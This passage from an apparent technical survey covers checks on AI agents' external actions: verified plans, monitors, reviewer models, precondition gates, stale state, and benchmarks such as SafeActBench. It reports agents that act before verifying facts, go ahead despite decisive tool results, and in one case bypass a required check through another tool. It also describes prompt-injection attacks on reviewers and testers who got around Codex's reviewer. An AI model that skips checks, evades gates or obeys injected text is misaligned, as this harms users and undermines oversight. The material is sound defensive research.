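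### Formally verified plans

A company can write down which facts an agent must check and then have a program prove that a plan includes those checks. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks such as cancelling airline tickets. A language model writes the plan in a small programming language, spelling out each tool call and decision. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys a set of rules.

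One rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only if none of its flights has flown. Formally, every call to the cancellation tool must come after a call to a tool named No-Flown that returned "true" for the same reservation. He et al. give the example of a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if this was within the last 24 hours. The steps are sensible, but the plan never calls No-Flown, so Soteria rejects it before any tool runs. The language model then has to repair the plan, for example by adding the No-Flown query and a branch for the case where a flight has flown.

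The proof concerns the plan, which the agent may not follow. Soteria therefore also has a monitor that checks each call against the rules just before the call runs. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents broke the rules 13 times with unverified plans, 10 times with verified plans, 12 times when ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures were added, and 0 times with the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 27, 24, 22 and 0.

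The complete system had no violations across 207 tasks and four models. This follows largely from its design, because the monitor blocks any call that would break one of the rules that He and colleagues use to count violations. A mistake in the rules would not show up in this count. He and colleagues say they corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

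The success rates are more informative, because an agent that refused every request would also break few rules. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 per cent for the best alternative. On a harder set of tasks involving files and documents, its success rate was only 18.6 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent without any safeguard.

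The proof also depends on a description of each tool, which He and colleagues call its contract. The contract states what the tool requires and what it guarantees. A language model drafts the contracts and a person checks them. Dafny never contacts the airline's database, so it cannot check that the tools behave as described. He and colleagues list accurate contracts among the conditions for their proofs to hold.

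Soteria can catch some false descriptions once the tools run. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is not marked as cancelled, the result contradicts the contract, and Soteria stops the run because the proof is no longer reliable. But if No-Flown wrongly returns "true" because the airline's records are late, the answer has the expected form and the agent proceeds. The formal rule also requires the query to come before the cancellation but does not limit how long before. *Agents as Software* notes that checks using evidence from earlier in a run similarly work only if the facts are still usable when the agent acts.

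For orders_copy, the company could require a successful call to a tool named No-Clients before any agent drops a database. The agent's original plan would fail verification because it lacks this call, and a repaired plan would pass. But suppose the contract specifies that No-Clients returns "true" only if no service uses the database, while the tool checks only which accounts are connected at that moment. At ten in the morning, when the invoicing service isn't connected, it would return "true". Dafny would have proved the plan correct, the monitor would allow the drop, and the invoicing service would fail that night.

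## Reviewers that can query the system themselves

A company can combine the two checks by giving the reviewing model read access to the system. Before judging the plan to drop orders_copy, the reviewer could query the server for accounts that have connected in the past month, search the billing team's configuration files for the database's name, and use the results to decide what to check next. StateMirror's fixed rules derive conditions only from the proposed action, whereas a model can also use general knowledge of how companies use databases.

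### What read access changes

In the invented example of a million cases, the evidence looked safe for 5,000 databases that were in use and 902,500 that were not, so 0.55 per cent of these databases were in use. Suppose a reviewer reads this evidence correctly, then queries the server every time and follows the answer, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It approves only 50 of the 5,000 harmful drops, and 0.006 per cent of all the drops it approves are of databases in use. If it queries the server in only one case in ten, chosen at random, it approves 4,505 of the harmful drops, and the share is still 0.50 per cent.

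Several reviewers with read access can still be limited by shared evidence. If all three send the same question to the same tool, they get the same answer. A tool that checks only current connections, for example, would mislead all three. The same problem arises if the reviewers and the agent all consult an inventory of databases that nobody has updated since the billing team moved its service.

A reviewer may also look only where the agent pointed. If the agent cites the team note, a reviewer that opens it will find the quoted words and may count the claim as confirmed. To find the invoicing service, the reviewer has to search for evidence against the claim in places the agent never mentioned.

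### How Sauron gathers evidence

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a verifier called Sauron that collects its own evidence. Sauron grades an agent's finished work against a list of criteria and does not approve or block actions. In one example, a user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replied only that it had updated the report. The criteria included these:

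- The stored savings goal is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the report matches the account data the agent retrieved.
- The agent consulted the Chase bank account before it reported the total.

Sauron can check the first in the final state of the user's files and data. The third requires the record of the agent's tool calls, and the second requires both. Sauron proceeds in four steps:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. It also writes a summary of the run, which can suggest where to look but cannot count as evidence.
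2. For each group, an "investigator" model sends read-only queries to the final state and the record. Each answer has a size limit, so the investigator first searches broadly and then requests specific values.
3. The investigator proposes claims and gives the location of the source for each. A separate component retrieves the source again. It compares exact values mechanically, and passes claims that need interpretation to a model that receives only the claim and the source.
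4. The investigator proposes a verdict for each criterion. Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it, and saves a receipt listing those claims and their sources.

In the example, the investigator found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data, so the second criterion was not met. If Sauron runs out of its allotted queries, time or text before it can decide a criterion, it records "not met" and adds a marker that evidence is missing.

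The check in the third step covers only whether the team note describes orders_copy as a test copy. The note does, so the check would pass. Whether anyone looks beyond the note depends on the investigator.

### The comparison on 100 episodes

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 episodes in which Claude Opus 4.8 had worked as a personal assistant in a simulated environment. Two people independently graded 2,586 criteria, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Of these criteria, 411 were process criteria, which covered how the agent worked, and 2,175 were outcome criteria, which covered the result. The annotators could see the final state as well as the record, so their labels avoid the weakness of labels made from the record alone. The agent failed about 30 per cent of the criteria.

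Sauron and four existing verifiers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the same episodes. Every verifier received the agent's final reply. F1 here measures how well each verifier identified unmet criteria.

| Verifier | Other evidence it could inspect | F1, all criteria | F1, process | F1, outcome | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and record | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
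| Archipelago | Snapshots of the state before and after | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and record | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |

Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both sources but did little better than a program that marked every criterion "not met", which would score about 0.46. Access is of little use if a verifier doesn't find the relevant evidence. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed procedure designed for coding tasks, and it read about 2 million tokens in the whole run, compared with Sauron's 67 million.

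Even a weak model did well when it had suitable queries. Sauron scored 0.91 with the small GPT-5.6 Luna and cost $7.80 for all 100 episodes. Autorubric, which read only the agent's reply, never scored above 0.70 with any of the eight models tested.

Averaged over the eight models, Sauron led Gandalf by 0.07 on process criteria and 0.01 on outcome criteria. The larger lead on process criteria is unsurprising because Gandalf could not inspect the record. Sauron may also have had an advantage because Sanayei and colleagues chose its budgets using 50 other episodes from the same collection, while the other verifiers mostly ran with their default settings.

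A test on 860 verdicts measured the effects of Sauron's parts separately. Removing its queries of the record lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the check of each claim against its source lowered F1 by only 0.03 and reduced the cost by 40 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from querying the record.

Sanayei and colleagues also altered recorded episodes to create 637 pairs, nearly all with one faulty version and one clean version. Sauron detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean versions. When Autorubric also received the full record, it detected 84 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of the clean versions.

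In one type of fault, much like the two companies with identical records, the researchers changed a stored value but left the agent's record and reply as they were, so Autorubric received the same text for both versions. Its score, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, was −0.94. Because Autorubric could not tell the versions apart, it more likely declined to judge than flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones, which is how Sanayei and colleagues interpret negative scores. The scoring counts a missing verdict as an error on both versions, so a verifier that usually declined would score this low. If so, declining was sensible, because the text did not show whether the value had changed. Sauron, which could inspect the stored value, scored 0.90.

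On the original 100 episodes, Sauron disagreed with the human labels 65 times. All but three disagreements were about how to read a criterion, such as whether "May 22" was enough when the criterion required "May 22, 2026". In another case, the annotators considered a claim about a company filing unsupported, but Sauron accepted it because the project tracker contained a milestone labelled "LLC filed". Such an entry does not establish that anyone filed the papers.

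### From grading to approval

Sauron's scores do not show how often a similar reviewer would approve a harmful action. Sauron inspects a saved outcome, whereas a reviewer that acts beforehand can check only the preconditions. Sauron also starts with human-written criteria. A reviewer of the plan to drop orders_copy would have to work out for itself that nobody else should be using orders_copy, unless the company had already listed that precondition.

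The rules of evidence are easier to reuse. A reviewer could be required to cite a source for every precondition, and a separate program could retrieve the source again. Sauron's default is also safer for deletions than StateMirror's, because a reviewer that followed it would block the drop if it could not read the server's connection history. Sauron accepts an empty search result as proof of absence only if the search covered everything relevant.

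When the text and the system conflict, the reviewer needs a rule for which to trust. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, relies on a comparison of states whenever that can settle a requirement, and nothing in the agent's dialogue can overturn a failed comparison. Under this rule, the agent's arguments could not override a record showing that the invoicing service connected last night.

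A reviewer's inspections can themselves change the system. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a model called the Judge can ask a second model, the Probe, to inspect a live graphical environment. The Probe is instructed only to inspect, but each inspection starts from whatever state the previous one left. On a production server, it is safer to give the reviewer a read-only account.

Such reviews are too slow to run before every command, but they are worth running before one that deletes a 240-gigabyte database. In the test with altered episodes, Sauron took an average of 30 seconds and cost 21 cents to judge a single criterion.

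### Coding agents whose reviewers can look

OpenAI's Codex has a reviewer that can query the system itself. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses they can reach. When the agent needs to go beyond these limits, a second Codex agent decides whether the action may run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action. It can also run read-only checks to gather missing context, "but it does so rarely".

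Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. In synthetic tests, it denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions. These figures do not isolate the effect of the read-only checks. If the reviewer rarely queries the system, it bases most approvals on the text it shares with the agent, though it may query in the cases where doing so matters most.

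An earlier OpenAI study, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5 as a reviewer of proposed code changes, with and without access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. With both, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

Anthropic documents an experimental Claude Code feature called an agent hook, which can start a second agent before a tool call runs. The user gives this agent an instruction, such as to check that no configuration file mentions the database about to be dropped. The agent can read and search files for up to 50 turns before it allows or blocks the call. It would find the invoicing service if the billing team's configuration were among those files. Anthropic recommends command hooks instead for production use. These run a fixed program,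 which could send a state query to the database server.

### Hostile text in the evidence

A reviewer that gathers evidence may read text written by an attacker. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that this is dangerous because a language model receives instructions and data in the same context, with no strict separation between them. In its example, a web page contains a hidden instruction to delete all the user's files, and an agent that retrieves the page as data may follow the instruction. Similarly, a reviewer might read the comment "The owner has approved deletion" in a database and take it as permission.

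Auto mode's classifier never receives tool results, so hostile text in them cannot reach it, but it also cannot check where "job abc123" came from. Codex's reviewer can check because it reads tool outputs, but those outputs may contain hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 99.3 per cent on three kinds of synthetic attack, but testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

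The agent itself can write misleading text. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text an agent has written into the files or the record can sway Sauron's model-based checks. For example, if the agent saved a note that orders_copy was "confirmed unused", a reviewer might later treat the note as independent evidence.

### Passing values instead of text

Part of the remedy is to give the reviewer facts without the surrounding text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) splits an agent into two models, one that reads untrusted text and one that chooses actions. Only restricted types of data, such as whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values, can pass from the first to the second. A number cannot contain an instruction, but hostile text may still mislead the first model into returning a wrong one.

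A fixed query avoids this because no model has to read the text. For orders_copy, a program could return the time of the last write and the number of accounts that connected in the past month. The reviewer would receive a timestamp and the number 2. An attacker who can write to the database could still change these values, but could not use them to send the reviewer a message.

The number 2 does not show whether the accounts belong to a backup program or to the invoicing service. The account names would show this, but someone may have chosen a name to mislead the reviewer. The program could instead look up each account in a list the company maintains and return one of a few fixed labels, such as "backup", "live service" or "unknown". The reviewer could then block the drop if any account is labelled "live service" or "unknown".

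A model can also handle a value without reading it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a model that stores a value from an untrusted document, such as an email address, under a variable name. The model that chooses actions can use the variable but never receives its content. A harness could treat "job abc123" similarly by checking whether the identifier appeared in a job listing and whether the user owns the job, then passing the reviewer only the two yes-or-no answers. This protects the reviewer's instructions but not the value itself. In a related example in the paper, hostile text in a calendar can still alter the content of an email the agent sends.

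Claude Code has a less strict version of this remedy. A hook can attach a short note about a tool result for auto mode's classifier. Anthropic warns against copying untrusted text into the note, but the note is free text, so the hook's author has to keep such text out. For hooks set up in Claude Code itself, the classifier treats the note as unverified and never as evidence of what the user wants. Claude Code also discards notes attached to file reads and searches, so a hook on a search of the billing team's configuration could not use a note to tell the classifier that orders_copy was still in use.

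## When a query must come before an external action

Every state query takes time, and a false alarm can delay a harmless action. Whether a harness should send a query depends on how likely the agent's assumption is to be wrong and how much damage the action would do if it is.

### The decision rule

Suppose an action is safe only if one assumption is true. Let p be the probability that the assumption is false, given everything known so far, and let L be the loss if the agent acts when it is false. The expected loss from acting without a query is then pL.

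Sending a query costs c. If the assumption is false, the query detects this with probability d, and the harness stops the action. If the assumption is true, the query still raises a false alarm with probability f, and the action has to wait while someone looks into it, at a cost of D. The average cost with a query is therefore

c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fD.

The query is worth sending if this is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives the rule:

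p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D

The left side is the average loss that the query prevents, and the right side is the loss from running the query plus the average loss from needless delays.

For the plan to drop orders_copy, take p as 0.55 per cent, the lowest figure that approvals based on the same text could reach in the earlier example. Suppose also that losing the invoices would cost $200,000, that a delay would cost $50, and that the query detects 99 per cent of databases in use and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the others. Then

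- p·d·L = 0.0055 × 0.99 × $200,000 = $1,089, and
- (1 − p)·f·D = 0.9945 × 0.01 × $50 = $0.50.

The harness should therefore send the query if it costs less than about $1,088. Looking up which accounts have connected to one database should cost far less.

These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. A $1 query is worth sending if the chance that the database is in use is above about 1 in 132,000. With p at 0.55 per cent, false alarms would make the query not worth sending only if a delay cost more than about $109,000.

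Changing the figures one or two at a time shows what matters most:

| Case | p | d | L | Average loss prevented | Average cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed the plan | 5% | 99% | $200,000 | $9,900 | $0.48 |
| Reviewers have approved it | 0.55% | 99% | $200,000 | $1,089 | $0.50 |
| Approved, but the query covers only current connections | 0.55% | 5% | $200,000 | $55 | $0.50 |
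| Approved, and one good query has found no users | 0.0056% | 99% | $200,000 | $11 | $0.50 |
| An edit that takes $2 of work to undo | 0.55% | 99% | $2 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Review reduces the value of a query from $9,900 to $1,089, but more approvals of the same kind cannot reduce it further. A second query with independent errors is worth only about $11, so there is little reason to query the same fact again. For the edit, false alarms would cost more than the losses the query prevents, even if the query were free.

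The query about current connections easily passes the test if it costs a dollar, but still leaves an average loss of $1,045. The rule only determines whether a given query is better than none. If several queries are possible, the harness should choose the one that prevents the most loss after subtracting its cost. Here, that is the query covering the past month.

Sometimes the query gives no answer, perhaps because the harness lacks permission to read the connection history. That is a good reason to wait, because dropping the database anyway would cost $1,100 on average, while waiting for someone to find out would cost about $50.

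The rule treats a 1-in-180 chance of losing $200,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,100, but a small company that could not survive the larger loss should query in more cases than the rule requires. The detection rate used in the rule must also be the query's rate in cases where the text looks safe, which is much lower than 99 per cent if the query relies on the same mistaken note.

### When to require a query

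A company can't estimate all these numbers for every tool call, but it can write a simpler rule. Before an action that is hard to undo, the harness must query the live system if the action relies on a fact that can change or that the agent only inferred. The query must be about the exact target of the action.

L depends partly on how hard the action is to undo. A wrong setting may take a minute to correct, but a deleted database may be gone for good.

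The source of a fact affects p. An agent that just created a temporary folder can be fairly sure nobody else needs it. The agent has much less reason to be sure about orders_copy, because it inferred the database's status from a name and an old note, and other teams can start using a database without telling anyone.

The query has to check the same object that the action will change. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to refund charge C2 as a duplicate. The agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that the company can refund it, and how much it was. If the agent looks up charge C1 and reads $49.99, it has learned nothing about C2, even if C2 happens to be $49.99 as well. Similarly, querying orders_copy on the test server gives the agent no information about the production database.

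An action can also depend on facts that earlier actions create. If the agent must quote the refund number to the customer, it has to wait until the refund returns that number, R42. Some of the facts that a multi-step plan depends on do not exist when the plan starts, so the harness may need to query before each consequential step.

### Exceptions

In a sandbox, L is close to zero because the agent can damage only copies. This is true only if the sandbox is cut off from live services, so someone should check the system to confirm that it is before the agent starts.

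Edits that version control can reverse usually need no query either, but the harm an edit can do depends on what reads the file. Some agents in Ji and colleagues' test edited the file in which a tool records a server's state. Restoring the old version of such a file might not undo what the server did in the meantime.

A separate query is also unnecessary if the tool checks the precondition itself. Some database servers refuse to drop a database while anyone is connected to it, so a harness doesn't need to query current connections first. Such a conditional write also checks the precondition at the moment of the change. But the built-in check covers only current connections, so a harness would still have to query the connection history to find a service that connects at night.

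Finally, some reads can be harmful. Comparing every row of a 240-gigabyte database with other copies could slow down the invoicing service, and searching employees' email for mentions of orders_copy would expose private messages. These harms count toward c. A smaller or less intrusive query may be good enough, or the agent can ask the owner.

### Facts and permission

A query cannot establish what is permitted, but it can sometimes supply the facts that permission depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that the user approves and that look reasonable from the agent's context, but that break the organisation's rules because of facts outside that context. For example, a user tells an agent to send everything in a folder. Even if the user is allowed to use the email tool, whether the agent may send the documents depends on who the recipient is,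 what each document is for and where it came from.

A harness could query the company's records for the recipient's employer and the document's classification. It would also need a rule, written by somebody with authority, for which recipients may have which documents. For orders_copy, a record might show that the billing team owns the invoices, and a company rule might require that team's consent before anyone deletes them. In that case, the user's own "Yes, drop orders_copy" would not be enough.

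### Right results without a check

Agents often skip a query and get the right result anyway. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final state of the database is correct, and a test that compares only final states counts the task as a success.

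Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near miss, or latent failure. An example would be dropping the database without first running a query at the company where nobody uses orders_copy. The agent would free the disk space and do no harm, and its owner might conclude that the agent could safely handle such requests.

To find near misses, Rabinovich and colleagues use ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a company's written policy into small programs called guards. Each guard belongs to a tool that changes something. The guard for cancellations, for instance, fetches the reservation and checks whether the customer made it less than 24 hours ago. The search for near misses then works as follows:

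1. Find a call in the agent's record that changed something, such as a cancellation.
2. Run the guard for that call with the same inputs, and note which read-only calls the guard makes.
3. Search the earlier part of the record for each of those reads, or for another read that would have supplied the same information.
4. If the agent made none of the equivalent reads, count a near miss.

The third step matters because an agent can often learn the same fact in several ways. For example, it could find a reservation's booking date by looking up that reservation or by listing all the customer's reservations.

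Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Near misses occurred in 8 to 17 per cent of the runs that included a change, depending on the model. The measure only requires that a suitable read came before the change, so it does not show whether the agent took the answer into account.

The share is higher when researchers count individual calls. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted the completed changes in successful tasks for which the agent had skipped at least one lookup that the policy required. With an ordinary agent, the rate was 25.4 per cent for airline tasks and 47.6 per cent for retail tasks. PolicyGuide, which guides an agent through the whole workflow, reduced the rates to 15.6 and 34.7 per cent.

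All the tasks ended in the correct state, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. They do show that success on such tests is weak evidence that an agent checks before it acts. In a second example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a clinic's customer mentions being a Gold member, which entitles them to a discount, and almost every agent accepts this without looking it up. Skipping the lookup does no harm when the customer is telling the truth, but a customer who lies could get a discount they aren't entitled to.

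### SafeActBench

Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a benchmark that scores the check as well as the result. It has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service, computer infrastructure, finance and healthcare. In 86 cases, the agent only has to judge a fixed action as "allow", "block" or "defer". In the other 570, it has to investigate with read-only tools and then take one action, several actions or none.

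The case lists the facts the agent must establish before each action. A program keeps a ledger of what the agent has learned, from which call, and about which customer, charge or device. The agent passes only if the ledger contains every required fact, for the right target, before the agent acts. In control tests, the program rejected all 20 records with evidence about the wrong target and all 30 with outdated evidence.

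| Agent | Judging a fixed action | Investigating, then taking one action | Acted before the investigation was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 in ZCode | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

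The last column is a share of the runs in which the agent tried to act. Whenever Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code finished investigating before it acted, it took the correct action. Its failures in these cases came almost entirely from acting too early.

The two columns use different cases and standards, so the gap between 97.7 and 60.3 per cent does not by itself show that gathering evidence is harder than judging it. To pass a single-action case, an agent had to make about 6.5 specific reads on average, choose the right action and fill in every detail correctly.

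Lin and colleagues ran two further tests to find out how much the choice of cases mattered. They gave three configurations of DeepSeek and GLM the same 100 single-action cases in both forms. The agents judged 95 to 99 per cent of the cases correctly when they were given all the evidence and a proposed action, but passed 28 to 52 per cent when they had to investigate and act on their own. The different choice of cases therefore does not explain the gap.

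In both forms of the other test, the agents were given a proposed action and only had to judge it. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was right in all 99 cases when it was given the evidence, and in 94.9 per cent when it had to find the evidence itself. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was also about 5 points. So these agents can usually find enough evidence to judge an action that someone else proposes. They do much worse on the stricter test, where they have to work out the action themselves and complete every required read first.

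This is encouraging for reviewers with read access, whose job is to give a verdict on a proposed action. But the second test scored only the verdict, so it does not prove that they would investigate thoroughly. A reviewer could approve a harmless action without checking it, which would be another near miss.

An agent can't do well on SafeActBench by refusing everything. In 175 cases the agent should not act, but it passes only if it first completes the investigation that shows why. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code stopped too early in 34.9 per cent of these cases. If an agent refuses to drop orders_copy but never queries the server, it avoids the damage, but the user still has a full disk and doesn't know whether the database is in use.

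Some of the failures may be due to strict grading. In one case, Claude submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task, but the program blocked it from closing the filing because Claude had not read one legal rule. Reviewers from the research team checked 300 of the program's verdicts on whether evidence supported an action and disagreed with only five, though their membership in the team means the audit was not fully independent.

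### When the evidence is missing

An agent that acts early may have guessed that the missing facts would turn out fine, as they often do. Lin and colleagues tested how agents react when a fact is unavailable by removing one decisive record from each of 43 single-action cases. The agent could still call the tool that normally returned the record.

The three models tested still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 per cent of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the affected tool at some point, but Lin and colleagues caution that it may have queried a different record, or queried only after acting. In 22 of the cases, they also changed a record so that it contradicted a precondition. This reduced the share of cases with an action by 54.5 to 70 percentage points, so the agents responded to evidence, though not reliably.

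Lin and colleagues then varied what the agents were told about the gap. The figures are the number of cases, out of 43, in which the agent acted:

| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task, with one record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| The same, with a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The same, with the relevant tool responses laid out | 18 | 14 | 13 |
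| The same, with a claim by the requester that the record is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The warning made no clear difference. The requester's claim made the agents much more cautious, perhaps because it drew their attention to the record they could not find. The sample is small and includes neither Claude nor GPT, but it gives little support to the idea that a general instruction to be careful will prevent unsupported actions.

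Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found a similar weakness in a wider range of models. They created 263 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent should do as the user asks. The second task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets none.

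The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59.1 per cent of the tasks they should not have carried out. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28 per cent. An agent would face conflicting evidence if the team note called orders_copy a test copy but the server reported a connection last night.

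According to the decision rule, an agent should be more careful when L is large, but the models in this test were not. They correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that would change something and 61.8 per cent of the tasks that only involved retrieving information. This difference mostly disappeared when Liu and colleagues counted only pairs in which the model could complete the other version of the task.

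An agent may go ahead even after a query returns a fact that should stop it. In some tasks, the reason to hold back appeared only once the agent started using its tools. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool result and went ahead anyway.

Other agents queried too late. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In a real airline system, this could have left the customer without a seat. A language model generated the tasks, and each model attempted each task only once, so the exact rates are uncertain. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

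### Asking the agent or enforcing the query

A company can instruct its agent to query the live system before acting, or have the harness refuse the action until the query has succeeded. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 97 simulated requests to a bank. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before it changed anything.

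The first approach was to add about 4,600 tokens of written instructions, which covered verification among other procedures. These helped most with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often skipped verification. When the agent received all the documents it needed, the share of tasks in which it made a change before verifying the customer fell from 41.7 to 15.6 per cent. However, the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 25 to 15.6 per cent. The instructions made no significant difference for models that already verified most customers.

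Lim and colleagues also built an agent around a state machine, a program that divides the conversation into phases such as greeting, verification and execution. The program gives the model different tools in each phase and is supposed to allow changes only after verification. But it sometimes identified the wrong phase, and the agent could then make a change without verifying the customer.

Their PreconditionGateAgent has no phases. The model can use all its tools in any order, but the harness intercepts every call that would change something. If no verification has succeeded, it returns a request to verify the customer instead of running the call. Lim and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

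| Version of the agent | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check at each call | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

All 467 changes made with the new gate came after verification. That result follows from the design, as it did for Soteria's monitor. The more useful finding is that the agent solved about as many tasks with the gate as without a safeguard. The gate more than doubled the cost per task, but the increase was only 1.3 cents.

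The test used one model and ran each task once. Without the gate, that model had violated the rule in only about four tasks, so the gate had little to correct. Lim and colleagues did not try the gate on Claude Haiku 4.5, where frequent interruptions might have affected the agent's work more. The gate also accepts any successful verification call, so its protection depends on how well that call establishes who the customer is.

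For orders_copy, a gate could require the agent to query the connection history before it drops a database. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this is too weak, because an agent can read the decisive answer and proceed anyway. A safer gate would have the harness send the query itself, using the database name from the pending command, and block the drop unless the answer shows no recent users. ToolGuard's cancellation guard works this way, fetching the reservation and checking the date itself.

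Such a gate enforces only the preconditions that someone has written down, and only for the calls it covers. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. A gate on the database server's drop command would not have saved Alexey Grigorev's course data, because Terraform deleted the database through the cloud provider. The company has to list every tool that can delete a database and put the same check in front of each one.

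## When the answer goes out of date, and how to confirm the effect

Even if the harness queries the server itself before it drops orders_copy, another person or program can change the system between the answer and the drop. After the drop, the harness also needs to check what happened, because a tool can report a failure when the change went through, or a success when nothing changed.

### The gap between check and use

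Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In a classic attack, a program checks that a user is allowed to write to a file, then the attacker swaps the file for a link to a protected one just before the program writes.

Changes can also happen by accident. Suppose that a fact changes at random, once a day on average. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance that the fact has changed at least once after t minutes is

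1 − e^(−t/1440).

For a fact that changes once a year on average, the divisor is 525,600 instead.

| Time between query and action | Changes once a day | Changes once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.001% | 0.000003% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| 1 hour | 4.1% | 0.01% |
| 8 hours | 28% | 0.09% |
| 14 months | almost 100% | 69% |

The last row shows the age of the note about orders_copy. Even a fact that rarely changes may well have changed in that time.

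The drop becomes unsafe if an unused database comes back into use. The earlier example assumed that 5 per cent of such databases are in use. If they all came into use in the fourteen months after the note, the average rate is about once in 23 years for each database. At that rate, a ten-minute delay between a good query and the drop adds a risk of less than one in a million. Delay is a much bigger problem for a harness that queries current connections, because the answer changes every night.

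That change isn't random either. The invoicing service wrote to orders_copy at 2.14 this morning and will probably do so at about the same time tomorrow. A query at noon followed by a drop ten minutes later would avoid that write, but if the query ran at 2.13 and the drop at 2.15, the write would fall between them. An attacker can also wait for the check and then make the change. The formula is therefore useful only for accidental changes at unpredictable times.

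The longest delays often come from waiting for a person's approval. If the harness queries the server at six in the evening and the owner approves the drop at nine the next morning, the answer is fifteen hours old. The harness should query again after the approval, as close to the drop as it can.

Permission can go out of date too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a time-limited permission for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. Without this, an agent that needed the right to delete one temporary database could still have that right an hour later, when it came across orders_copy.

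Rashidi also discusses a security flaw in Claude Code, which its developers have since fixed. When a user opened an untrusted project, older versions could run the project's code before the user had said whether they trusted it. He compares this with the gap between check and use, but the fault differs slightly because the program acted before it had an answer, rather than on an answer that was out of date. A harness that sends a query and a deletion together to save time would make the same mistake.

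### TOCTOU-Bench

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench to study this gap in agents' work. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. They kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve planted instructions.

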